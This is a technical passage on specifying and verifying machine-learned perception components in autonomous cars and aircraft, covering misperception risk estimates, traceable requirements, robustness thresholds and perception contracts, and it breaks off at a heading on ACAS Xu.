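The top claim of the linking argument is that the probability of a crash caused by misperception stays below a set limit, assuming all other components work as designed. The engineer divides this probability among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a series of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Failing to detect a distant car in a single image belongs to no pattern, because it would not cause a crash.

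Salay and colleagues work through one pattern, in which the detector fails to report a stopped car ahead. The detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and produces ten frames a second. Each pattern needs four claims, and the numbers from the first three are multiplied together.

| Claim | Question | Stopped-car example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How often does the scenario occur? | 0.0022 per frame |
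| Misperception rate | How often do the dangerous errors occur in that scenario? | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crash rate | How often do those errors end in a crash? | 1, the worst case |
| Coverage | Could any other misperception cause a crash in that scenario? | No, according to physics and simulation |

The exposure figure assumes a stopped car at every junction, with 500 m between junctions. The misperception rate depends on how many frames the component must miss to cause a crash. At 40 km/h, the shortest pause in braking that can lead to a collision is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The car also has a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects from frame to frame and drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames during an approach of at most 55 frames.

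The researchers then tested the detector on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. It missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5 per cent of 67 frames from crowded scenes. They raised these rates to 6.7 and 11.0 per cent to allow for sampling error. Assuming misses were independent, they calculated the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames as 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. They then weighted the two by how often each kind of scene occurs to get the figure in the table.

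Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the result, even though the detector missed a smaller proportion of the cars in them, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. The developers should therefore collect more crowded scenes before they redesign the detector. A recall figure for the whole data set would not have shown this.

Multiplying the three numbers gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the chance that any given frame is a crash of this kind. At ten frames a second, that allows one crash about every 126 hours of driving, or every 5,000 km, which is much too weak a guarantee for a car on public roads. The true rate may be far lower, since the researchers chose the worst case at several points.

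Several steps still depend on judgement. Someone has to list the scenarios and error patterns, and crashes that the lists don't cover go into a remainder, which the example doesn't quantify. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on an American catalogue of situations that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, but those crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in other ways. The example also leaves out errors about the stopped car's position or speed. Its weakest point is the assumption that misses are independent. The researchers concede that if a car looks unusual, a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it, which makes 14 misses hardly less likely than one.

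Engineers can use the same chain of formulas to estimate the risk of an existing detector or to turn a safety target into limits for a new one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such limits for an aircraft system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi. The safety assessment allows the learned component to overlook a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of images, again treating the misses as independent.

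Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not independent, but says the independence assumption only helps to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic image sequences. Without independence, however, a component can meet the limit per image and still violate the system requirement. Suppose a network recognises nine signs out of ten in every image of them, and the tenth in none. It meets the limit per image, yet it overlooks 500 times as many signs as the safety assessment allows. Only testing the whole component on realistic sequences would reveal this failure.

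### A lane-keeping requirement traced to a network

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the methods proposed for obtaining such requirements. Hawkins is also the first author of AMLAS, a guide to assuring machine-learning components. The survey found that neither AMLAS nor its companion guide for whole systems explains in detail how to structure the requirements, judge whether they are good enough or trace them to the system's requirements. Most research on requirements for machine learning did not treat the component as part of a larger system.

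The survey found no concrete solution for traceability in the rest of the literature. One proposal combined six modelling techniques and used a matrix to record which elements were related, but did not explain why. In the braking example, such a matrix would link "the car does not hit the pedestrian" to "the error is at most 2 m". It would omit the calculation with 6 m/s², so nobody could tell from it that the second statement no longer ensures the first on a wet road. Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest attaching a satisfaction argument to each link. They also found that robustness, roughly the ability to keep working when conditions such as the weather vary, has no agreed definition, although developers routinely write requirements for it.

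Later that year, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to fill the gap with an example in which a car drives along an American motorway at 31 m/s. A network finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers.

| Level | Main requirements |
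|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. |
| Perception | The error in the car's sideways position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The tracker does not extrapolate old markings for more than 0.94 seconds. |
| Learned component | There are limits on position errors, false markings and missed markings, including fewer than 94 frames in a row without a detection. |
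| Network | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910, precision is above 0.995, and the mean squared position error is below 0.66. |

Conventionally, this component would be required to send the positions of the lane markings to the tracker whenever the markings are visible. That requirement does not specify how accurate the positions must be or how often the network may be wrong. The researchers therefore use a template with fields for the context, the quantity to measure, the limit on that quantity, the number of images over which the limit applies, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence in the whole statement. They also give the paragraph that justifies each link between the lower levels.

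Some of those links are weaker than others. The researchers assume that errors persist from frame to frame, and calculate that the network's accuracy must be at least 0.973. They then choose 0.889, which they describe as a balance with "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This raises the permitted share of wrong outputs from 2.7 to 11.1 per cent, and they give no calculation showing that the mitigations make up for the difference. The limits on recall and precision are still based on the stricter figure.

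The stricter figure is hard to check. According to the paper, a failure rate that grows by a factor of 1.05 must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total over 143 frames, and the highest permissible starting rate is 0.027. That starting rate alone is far above the total, so the calculation must contain a further step. The researchers leave the full derivations to later work. The last limit in the table is given as 0.66 m, to match the limit on the sideways position, but a mean squared error is in square metres. A value of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, which is more than the perception requirement allows.

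These requirements apply only to one part of the operational design domain, such as driving in sunshine. To address robustness, the researchers add other parts, such as driving in rain, and attach requirements to each until the parts cover the whole domain. Engineers and domain experts decide which conditions need their own part. The researchers include the road surface but exclude the air temperature, because they expect only the road surface to affect how well the network detects lanes. If an excluded condition does affect detection, engineers will have no requirement to test the network under it.

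## Why learned components are hard to specify

The limits in the motorway example cover false and missed lane markings, and nobody can count either until someone has defined what a lane marking is. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists specifiability among the seven main challenges in certifying systems with learned components.

Learned components are hard to specify for four reasons, which weaken a satisfaction argument to different degrees. The concept to be learned may have no definition, or the specification may refer to things the component cannot sense. Developers may have only examples when they need a rule, and the scores they use may reward dangerous errors.

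### A concept without a complete definition

Developers train a network to find pedestrians because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, attribute this to how people form categories, which rules capture only in part and which also need examples. A description that requires two legs and an upright posture excludes a person in a wheelchair, while a looser one includes a mannequin in a shop window.

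Salay and Czarnecki's report examines the software part of ISO 26262, a prominent safety standard for cars, which assumes that each component's safety requirements are completely specified. They estimated how much of the recommended checking remains possible when a component has no such specification or nobody can interpret its implementation, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If the specification is missing but people can read the implementation, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. They give no figure for a component with both problems, which is the usual case for a neural network.

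Even without a definition of a pedestrian, people can look at an image and tell whether it shows one, which is enough to mark a test as passed or failed. But nobody can state a rule that covers all the images people haven't looked at.

Engineers can sometimes avoid having to define a hard concept such as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers use machine learning for a safety requirement only if they cannot specify it completely. Under this rule, developers could use it for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" but not for "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", which conventional signal processing can do with lidar or radar. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a requirement that the car stop for all obstacles covers pedestrians without defining them.

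Such a car will also stop for a drifting plastic bag, and some decisions depend on what the obstacle is. Salay and Czarnecki mention a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person. More commonly, the car has to identify an obstacle to predict how it will move. A pedestrian may change direction at any moment, so the car has to leave more room than it would for an object whose path can be predicted from physics alone.

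### Pixels and the scene behind them

The 2 m limit in the braking example breaks Michael Jackson's rule about shared phenomena because the network receives only pixels, while the true distance is a fact about the street. The limit applies to the network, the camera and the scene together, so a supplier who has only the network cannot test it.

Engineers accept radars specified by an error in metres, which is also a claim about the world, but a radar has a physical model to support that claim. The simplest kind of radar sends out a pulse and measures the time t until the echo returns. The distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so an error of 2 m corresponds to an error of about 13 nanoseconds in t. An engineer can check the timing in a laboratory and name the conditions under which the formula holds, for instance that the echo came straight back from the object. There is no such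 formula for determining from pixel values whether an image shows a pedestrian.

The rejoinder is right about recognition, but it goes too far if it means that cameras have no physical model at all. Geometry determines where a point on the road will appear in an image, so anyone who knows which pixels show a pedestrian's feet can calculate the distance. A radar measures the distance to whatever reflected the pulse, but the formula does not identify the object. The shared-phenomena objection is therefore strongest against the step that decides what is in the image, and an engineer can limit the objection by specifying that step separately from the measurement.

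Conditions on the input raise the same difficulty as claims about the output. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) aims to prove that a network developed by Audi never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The condition "the road bends to the right" is practically impossible to write as constraints on pixels. If the proof covers every possible image instead, it always fails on images that no camera would take, such as ones without texture.

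The researchers tried to learn the missing condition from images labelled by people. They trained a small classifier to recognise a right-hand bend from the numbers that the Audi network computes in one of its last layers. A verification tool then searched for values of those numbers for which the classifier detects a right-hand bend but the network's output is to steer far left. It found none within the bounds that the researchers had derived from the training data, so the proof holds only while the numbers computed from the car's images stay within those bounds.

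The tool could not prove the more useful property that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend. For another condition, the presence of vehicles in adjacent lanes, the classifier did barely better than chance. Cheng and colleagues think the network had discarded this information because its output did not depend on it. The classifier also has no specification of its own, and the proof does not cover any image in which it fails to recognise a bend.

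### Examples in place of a rule

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the training data could count as the detailed requirements of a learned component. In supervised learning, an algorithm turns labelled examples into a network, much as a programmer turns detailed requirements into code.

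Engineers can also write requirements for the data and check that the data meets them. Mattioli and colleagues start from the operational design domain and list attributes that describe each sample, which for a car might include the weather and the type of road. The data set then has to cover the required variety, which can take a very large number of samples. Ten attributes with five values each have almost ten million combinations, and Mattioli and colleagues concede that validly demonstrating performance may take millions of test samples in the worst case.

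Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification constrains a potentially infinite number of inputs, while a training set gives the right answer for only a finite number and may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain few of them. The network may also learn incidental details of the training images, and conditions on the road may come to differ from those in the data.

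A data set cannot replace the specification S in the argument D, S ⊢ R, because it entails nothing about images outside it. Consider a program that returns the stored label for every training image and "no pedestrian" for all other images. It agrees perfectly with the data set, but a car that relied on it would fail to detect pedestrians on the road and could hit them. Mattioli and colleagues also suggest counting the network's parameters among the detailed requirements, but the network would always meet those requirements because training produces the parameters.

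Requirements on the data still matter as grounds for believing that the network meets S, as Salay and Czarnecki accept. Their adapted version of the standard calls for the strongest behavioural specification developers can write, even if it is incomplete, and a specification of the data set in which high-risk inputs are better represented.

### Overlap scores and safety

Developers commonly score an object detector by intersection over union, but this score can rise while a car that uses the detector becomes less safe. The score is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover, so a perfect box scores 1.

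Suppose a camera sits 1.5 m above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The car uses the bottom edge of the box, where the pedestrian's feet touch the road, to calculate how far away the pedestrian is. At 30 m, the feet appear 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 pixels below the horizon, and a person 1.7 m tall is about 57 pixels high. The table compares three boxes of the correct width.

| Error in the predicted box | Overlap score | Reported distance |
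|---|---|---|
| Top edge 10 pixels too high | 57/67 = 0.85 | 1,500/50 = 30 m |
| Bottom edge 6 pixels too high | 51/57 = 0.89 | 1,500/44 = 34 m |
| Bottom edge 6 pixels too low | 57/63 = 0.90 | 1,500/56 = 27 m |

The box that cuts off the feet scores higher than the box with too much space above the head. But it places the pedestrian 4 m too far away, twice the error that the braking example permits, while the box with extra space above the head gives the correct distance. The box that extends below the feet scores almost the same as the one that cuts them off, but it only makes the car brake early. These two errors get similar scores because the score measures area, whereas R depends on the bottom edge of the box and the direction of its error.

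This is the easiest of the four problems to solve. Once an engineer has derived a limit on how much a detector may overestimate distance, developers can measure that overestimate directly and keep the overlap score for comparing detectors during training.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki's main substitute for a complete specification is a partial one, a formal constraint that every input and its output must satisfy. One way to write it is with a precondition and a postcondition:

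∀I: pre(I) ⇒ post(I, F(I))

The component computes a function F. Whenever the input I meets the precondition, I and the output F(I) must together meet the postcondition. In their usage, a specification is complete only if it allows exactly one output for each input. A satisfaction argument does not need a complete specification. The 2 m limit in the braking example allows a range of reported distances, and R still follows from it.

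Their examples for a pedestrian detector are of several kinds:

| Kind of constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | A standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is a pedestrian. |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. |
| Invariant | The answer stays the same when the person moves to another position in the image, or when it snows. |
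| Context | A pedestrian is close to the road and is not in a shop window. |
| Probability | The heights of pedestrians follow a known distribution. |

Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the first two hold "with high likelihood", and a mannequin on the pavement is a counterexample to the sufficient condition. Checking whether an image meets that condition also requires definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to express in pixels than "pedestrian". They call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body with a model of jointed parts that a program can fit to an image, but developers have to train part of that model on examples too.

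The height rule is cruder but more practical, because the car can measure an object's height with another sensor. Salay and Czarnecki use it as a fallback. When the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. Applying the rule to every object would be unrealistic, since most things beside a road are less than 8 feet tall.

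Invariants avoid the need to define a pedestrian, but taken literally they can be too strong. One of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is that shifting the content of an image one pixel to the right should not change the detector's answer. If each shift drops the pixels at the right edge and fills the left edge with black, enough shifts turn any image completely black. A detector that satisfied the invariant would therefore have to give every image the same answer, which would make it useless. The invariant needs the condition that the pedestrian stays in view, and to check this, somebody has to know where the pedestrian is.

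Much research on verifying networks avoids such conditions by proving local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x if small changes to the pixels do not change its answer:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x′) = F(x)

Here x′ is the altered image, ‖x′ − x‖ measures how much its pixels differ from those of x, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Cheng and colleagues say this property is popular because people can state it without describing a set of images. It also satisfies Jackson's rule, since it refers only to pixels and outputs. But it does not require F(x) to be correct, so a network that misses a child in one image and in every nearly identical image is locally robust there. Engineers can check a statement about pixels using only the network, but they need statements about pedestrians to derive R.

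### Human performance as the yardstick

Local robustness also gives no basis for choosing ε, the limit on how much the input may change. Researchers usually choose it so small that people can barely see the change, while frost or glare alters an image far more. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit through experiments with people. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either.

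They measure the size of a change on a scale from 0 to 1, as Δᵥ = 1 − VIF. VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of image quality that comes close to human opinion and equals 1 for a perfect copy. Δᵥ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. From this they build two requirements, which apply only to changes that people tolerate:

- Correctness-preservation: the network's accuracy on the altered images is at least as high as on the originals.
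- Prediction-preservation: the network keeps its original answer for the altered images at least as often as it does for images with minimal changes. Nobody needs to know the right answer to check this.

To find out what people tolerate, the researchers showed about 2,000 participants images for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. They used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness, contrast and image compression, chosen with a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They altered 1,000 images for each kind and collected five judgements on every altered and original image. They then looked for the value of Δᵥ at which people's performance fell significantly. For frost, people's accuracy held until Δᵥ reached 0.84, and their consistency held until it reached 0.91.

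None of the 13 trained classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The accuracy of one network for low-resolution images fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent under changes in contrast that people tolerate. The tests also revealed weaknesses that an established benchmark had missed. Under image compression, one network ranked second of seven on both the benchmark and correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation, because compression often changed its predictions.

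All 13 networks failed, but the test is very strict, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right on 99.5 per cent of the clean images and 99.1 per cent of those with added noise. To pass, given the test's margin of error, it would have had to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which is impossible from 99.5 per cent. Several networks came close on prediction-preservation, which the researchers take as a sign that the requirements are achievable.

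The requirements are also relative to a network's performance on the unchanged images. In a small worked example by Hu and colleagues, a network that recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness satisfies correctness-preservation, so a developer also has to set a minimum accuracy. The thresholds hold only for one task and one kind of image. For frost, the limit on accuracy was 0.84 on a standard set of photographs and 0.61 on the low-resolution images. Hu and colleagues expect the method to extend from classifying images to detecting objects, with average precision as a suitable performance measure. Average precision usually counts a detection as correct if its overlap score is above a threshold, so a network could meet the requirement while its distance errors grow.

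A requirement of this kind gives a robustness property a defensible range, which ε does not. It may not be strict enough for a particular vehicle, because people's ability to recognise a car in a fifth of a second has no fixed relation to the error that the vehicle's brakes and speed allow. An engineer still has to derive that error limit from R.

### Language and vision-language models as components

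The detectors described so far return answers in a fixed form, such as a label or a box. Foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and adapted to many tasks, can produce open-ended output. For example, a vision-language model given an image and a question might answer in free text that someone could be about to step out from behind a parked van. Before an engineer can limit the errors in such answers, someone has to define what must be true of the street for each possible answer to be correct.

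*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models. It proposes putting a symbolic world model between perception and planning. The world model is an explicit record of objects, their attributes and their relations in space and time. Requirements such as avoiding collisions are about objects, so planners, tests and proofs can all use this record. The foundation model helps fill in the record but never controls the vehicle directly.

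For each entry, such as a pedestrian, Zheng and colleagues want the component to supply a label along with the evidence for it, the place and time for which it is valid, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the prediction should be reliable. The interface also fixes the vocabulary, the units and the coordinate system. When its assumptions fail, the component should report "unknown" instead of guessing.

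This deals with the open-ended output, because a simple program can reject any entry outside the agreed vocabulary. It does not ensure that the entries match what is on the street. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if the component leaves a pedestrian out of the record, later reasoning may be formally correct but based on a wrong world model. They therefore treat these interface descriptions as statements of what the component should do and under which assumptions, which somebody still has to verify or test. The "unknown" answer also needs a limit, because a component that always gave it would never be wrong, but the car would never move.

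By their account, verification tools now work on networks as large as those that cars and aircraft use for control and perception, provided that somebody specifies the set of inputs. Network size is therefore less of an obstacle than it was a few years ago, but there is still no vocabulary for describing the inputs. Zheng and colleagues consider full verification of general-purpose foundation models a distant goal, partly because for many open-ended tasks it is difficult even to state what the model should do.

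They also think foundation models could help write specifications. An instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" is exact only once somebody has specified the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment. The knowledge needed to do this is scattered across regulations, accident reports and experts. Zheng and colleagues describe a system called TARGET, in which a foundation model translates traffic rules into a small formal language. Other software checks the translation and uses it to build driving scenarios that test the car. The check catches badly formed rules but may well pass a well-formed rule that omits an exception in the law, so Zheng and colleagues want people to review the translations too.

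## Proving the system safe with a contract in place of the network

Engineers who cannot define a lane marking in pixels can still work out which perception outputs would send a car off the road. The main formal technique for systems with a perception network relies on this. Engineers replace the camera and the network in the system model with a contract, a rule that lists every output perception may give for each true state of the world. They then prove that the system stays safe whichever of the listed outputs occur. They must also show that the real network never gives any others.

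### Correctness and conformance

Researchers call such a rule a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that assigns a set of outputs M(x) to each true state x and meets two conditions:

- Correctness: the closed loop satisfies R even if perception may return any value in M(x) whenever the true state is x.
- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the output of the real camera and network lies in M(x).

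"Environment" here means conditions such as light and fog, which change the image but not the vehicle's position or speed.

If both conditions hold, the real system satisfies R, because the proof of correctness covers everything the network does. In the formula D, S ⊢ R, the contract is S, correctness is the entailment, and conformance is the claim that the component meets S.

Each condition is easy to satisfy without the other. Every network conforms to a contract that permits all outputs, but some of those outputs would cause the controller to steer the car off the road. If the contract permits only the true value, the loop is as safe as the controller can make it, but no real network conforms to that contract.

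Engineers can prove that the system is safe if the network meets its contract, because the contract, the controller and the vehicle's motion are all formulas or programs. They usually only test whether the network meets the contract, because that also depends on the camera, the light and the road surface, for which nobody has an exact model.

One standard way to prove correctness is to find an inductive invariant, such as the set K in the braking example. This is a set of safe states that contains every starting state, and every step from a state in the set ends in the set. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) applies the method to database protocols, but it works the same way for a car.

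### A lane-keeping calculation

Suppose a car has to stay within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane. Its offset from the centre is x metres, positive to the right, and perception reports x + e, where e is the error. At each step the controller steers the car back by a fraction k of the reported offset, and wind or a bump adds a disturbance d:

x′ = x − k·(x + e) + d

Here x′ is the offset after the step, k is 0.5, and D includes the assumption that d never exceeds 0.1 m in either direction. The new offset is 0.5x − 0.5e + d, so in the worst case its size is 0.5|x| + 0.5|e| + 0.1. This is at most 0.9 if

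|e| ≤ (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5·|x|) / 0.5 = 1.6 − |x|

| True offset | Largest allowed error | Permitted reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (centre) | 1.6 m | −1.6 m to 1.6 m |
| 0.3 m | 1.3 m | −1.0 m to 1.6 m |
| 0.6 m | 1.0 m | −0.4 m to 1.6 m |
| 0.9 m (edge) | 0.7 m | 0.2 m to 1.6 m |

The last column gives the contract M(x). Under this contract, the offsets from −0.9 m to 0.9 m form an inductive invariant. A car that starts within 0.9 m of the centre therefore stays within that distance, whatever sequence of permitted errors the network makes.

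The allowed error at the centre is larger than the distance to the limit because the controller corrects only half of the reported offset before the next image arrives. The allowed error also depends on D. If gusts can push the car 0.3 m instead of 0.1 m, the allowed error at the edge falls from 0.7 m to 0.3 m.

This contract is stricter than R requires because it limits overestimates and underestimates equally. At the right-hand edge, an underestimate of more than 0.7 m is dangerous because the car steers back too little. An overestimate is harmless up to 2.5 m, at which point the car crosses the lane and just reaches the limit on the other side. The most permissive contract allows every report between 2x − 1.6 and 2x + 1.6. This range is the controller's weakest precondition, calculated separately for each true state.

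An average accuracy figure cannot express either contract. For example, two networks could be tested on images of which 1 per cent show the car more than 0.8 m from the centre. Network A is wrong by 0.1 m in most images but underestimates the offset by 0.8 m in that 1 per cent. Network B is wrong by 0.6 m in every image. The average error is about 0.11 m for A and 0.6 m for B, but only B conforms to the contract. When the car is at 0.9 m, network A estimates its offset as 0.1 m, so the car steers back by 0.05 m, and a gust of 0.1 m then takes it to 0.95 m. A worst-case error limit of 0.7 m in all states would be sufficient, but it would reject networks whose larger errors occur only near the centre.

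Network A is still safe if the car always starts within 0.3 m of the centre. Its errors there are at most 0.1 m, so the next offset is at most 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.3 m, and the car never reaches the states where the network fails. Conformance therefore matters only in states the system can reach. Li and colleagues concede that this looks circular, because the reachable states depend on the network. They start with a very rough overestimate of those states, build a contract that covers all of them, and use the contract to prove a much tighter requirement.

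### A contract for a lane-detection network

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (University of Illinois, 2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built a contract for a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. The perception system outputs the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The car may start up to 1.2 m from the centre and 15 degrees off the lane's direction, and must never be more than 2 m from the centre.

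The researchers divided the car's positions and headings into a grid, with cells of 0.3 m by 3 degrees in one version. For each cell, they collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's estimate from the true values. They centred the set of permitted estimates on this prediction, so the contract accounts for any systematic bias in the network.

They then used an optimisation program to find the distance from that centre to the nearest dangerous report, meaning one that would make the controller break the invariant in the next step. They set the radius of the permitted set just below that distance. Each set is therefore centred using the data and sized to meet the safety requirement, which makes the contract correct by construction. As a further check, they wrote a stand-in for perception that returns an arbitrary value from the permitted set, combined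 it with C code for the controller and the car's motion, and verified the result with CBMC, a tool that analyses C programs.

The researchers measured conformance as the percentage of LaneNet's reports on test images that fell inside the permitted sets. In the finest grid, several cells scored above 90 per cent. Scores were higher when the test images showed only two-lane roads instead of a mixture of two, four and six lanes. But a band of cells through the middle of the grid, including those where the car is centred and pointing straight ahead, had low scores.

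The cause is the chosen invariant, which requires that a combined measure of distance and heading error never increase. A similar requirement in the one-dimensional example would be that the offset never grow. Without any disturbance, this would allow an error of |x|, which is 0.9 m at the edge and zero at the centre, whereas the original contract allows the most error at the centre. With gusts of 0.1 m, even a perfect network could not meet the new requirement near the centre.

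Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure at the centre of the lane unimportant because the car is already where it should be. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but the proof requires conformance in every state it covers, and a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the centre. An invariant that only limits how far the car may stray from the centre would allow errors there.

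The second case study, a robot that drives between rows of corn, showed the same pattern. The robot must not turn more than 30 degrees from the direction of the rows or drift more than 0.228 m from the middle, at which point it hits the plants. The printed formula for the unsafe states joins the two violations with "and" instead of "or", so a robot that drifts into the corn at a small angle would count as safe. A proof cannot reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in the requirement R.

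### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues used a different construction for a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and angles. The approach starts 2.3 km from touchdown, and R requires the aircraft to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

In this construction, the data determine both the centres and the sizes of the permitted sets. The researchers sampled aircraft states and lighting conditions, ran the real perception software on the images, and made each set large enough to contain a chosen share of the outputs. A program then calculated every state the aircraft could reach if perception always returned a permitted value.

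If all the states reachable at some moment lie outside the required box, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only some do, it splits the region of starting positions and removes some lighting conditions, either those furthest from a chosen normal condition or those where perception is worst. It then builds a new contract from the remaining conditions and tries again.

For one region of starting positions, the algorithm found a correct contract after 12 rounds. It excluded much of the very dim and very bright light, as expected, and also conditions in which overall brightness was normal but sun glare hid the key points. In 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 landings under excluded conditions failed. The method therefore also helps engineers decide which lighting conditions belong in the operational design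 domain.

The weak point of the argument is whether the network conforms to the contract. The contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled outputs, and the target for the true rate was 90 per cent. Li and colleagues calculated that about 34,000 samples would put the measured rate within one percentage point of the true rate, with 99.9 per cent confidence, and they used 40,000. That calculation assumes the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, but they fitted it to the same samples, so the bound is only approximate.

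In the 30 simulated landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 outputs conformed to the contract. The other 410 amount to about 14 violations per landing, but the theorem applies only if there are none. One aircraft left the region that the program had calculated as reachable, though it stayed inside the boxes. The evidence that these landings were safe therefore comes from testing, while the proof explains why most perception errors do no harm. A second study, of a drone that flies through gates, relied on a contract that contained only 72.4 per cent of the sampled outputs. An engineer needs a probabilistic argument to draw a firm conclusion from a conformance rate below 100 per cent.

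### Working backwards to the weakest assumption

Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive the specification without any data from the network. They separate the controller and the vehicle's motion from the camera and the network. Their algorithm then calculates the weakest assumption about the camera and the network, which permits exactly those sequences of network outputs that keep the system safe.

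They describe each part as a labelled transition system, a diagram of states connected by arrows, with an event on each arrow. The events that matter here are updates of the vehicle's true state and estimates from the network. The researchers first check that the system is safe with perfect perception, since otherwise no assumption about the network would help. The algorithm then has five steps:

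1. Combine the controller and the vehicle's motion with a monitor that enters an error state when they violate the safety property, and hide all events except true states and estimates.
2. Mark a state as an error if a hidden event or an update of the true state can lead from it to an error, because the network cannot prevent either.
3. Merge states that the same sequence of visible events can reach. If any of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
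4. Add a harmless extra state for sequences that the controller and vehicle never produce, so that the assumption places no restriction on them.
5. Delete the error state and every arrow that leads to it. The remaining diagram is the weakest assumption.

Their case study is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that takes an image of an airport taxiway and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers divided the distance into three intervals (left, centre and right) and the heading into three as well. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right.

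Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading further right. From the assumption, the researchers derived a local specification for this state. It constrains a single network output instead of a sequence of outputs. The specification allows three outputs: the true state, "right of the line, heading straight" and "on the line, heading right". Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command.

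With nine possible outputs, the assumption on the estimates alone had 7 states, and the model of the controller and aircraft had 99. With 303 possible outputs, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709. Calculating this larger assumption took 82 seconds. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because the calculation does not include the network.

Whether TaxiNet meets the local specifications is a separate question. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran it on 11,108 images and estimated how often it confuses one interval with another. The table shows how often, based on these estimates, the network violates a local specification in two states. The calculation treats errors in distance and heading as independent, as their model does.

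| True state | Output exactly right | Output meets the local specification |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the line, heading left | 31% | 97% |
| Right of the line, heading right | 31% | 74% |

The network is equally accurate in both states, but its errors are dangerous about nine times as often in the second, where the aircraft is on the right. There, the network often reports a rightward heading as straight or leftward, and the controller may then fail to steer the aircraft back. On the left, the network usually gets the heading right, and its many errors about the distance rarely change the command. An accuracy figure for each state would therefore not show whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

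The researchers call their guarantee strong because it holds for any network that satisfies the assumption, but it still depends on D, which here is a simple model of the aircraft. In that model, an aircraft heading straight along the centre line stays there as long as the controller sends "go straight". The assumption, which covers only the network's estimates, therefore allows the network to always report "on the line, heading straight". In a crosswind, such a network would let the aircraft drift off the taxiway while still satisfying the assumption.

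### A network with a formal specification: ACAS Xu

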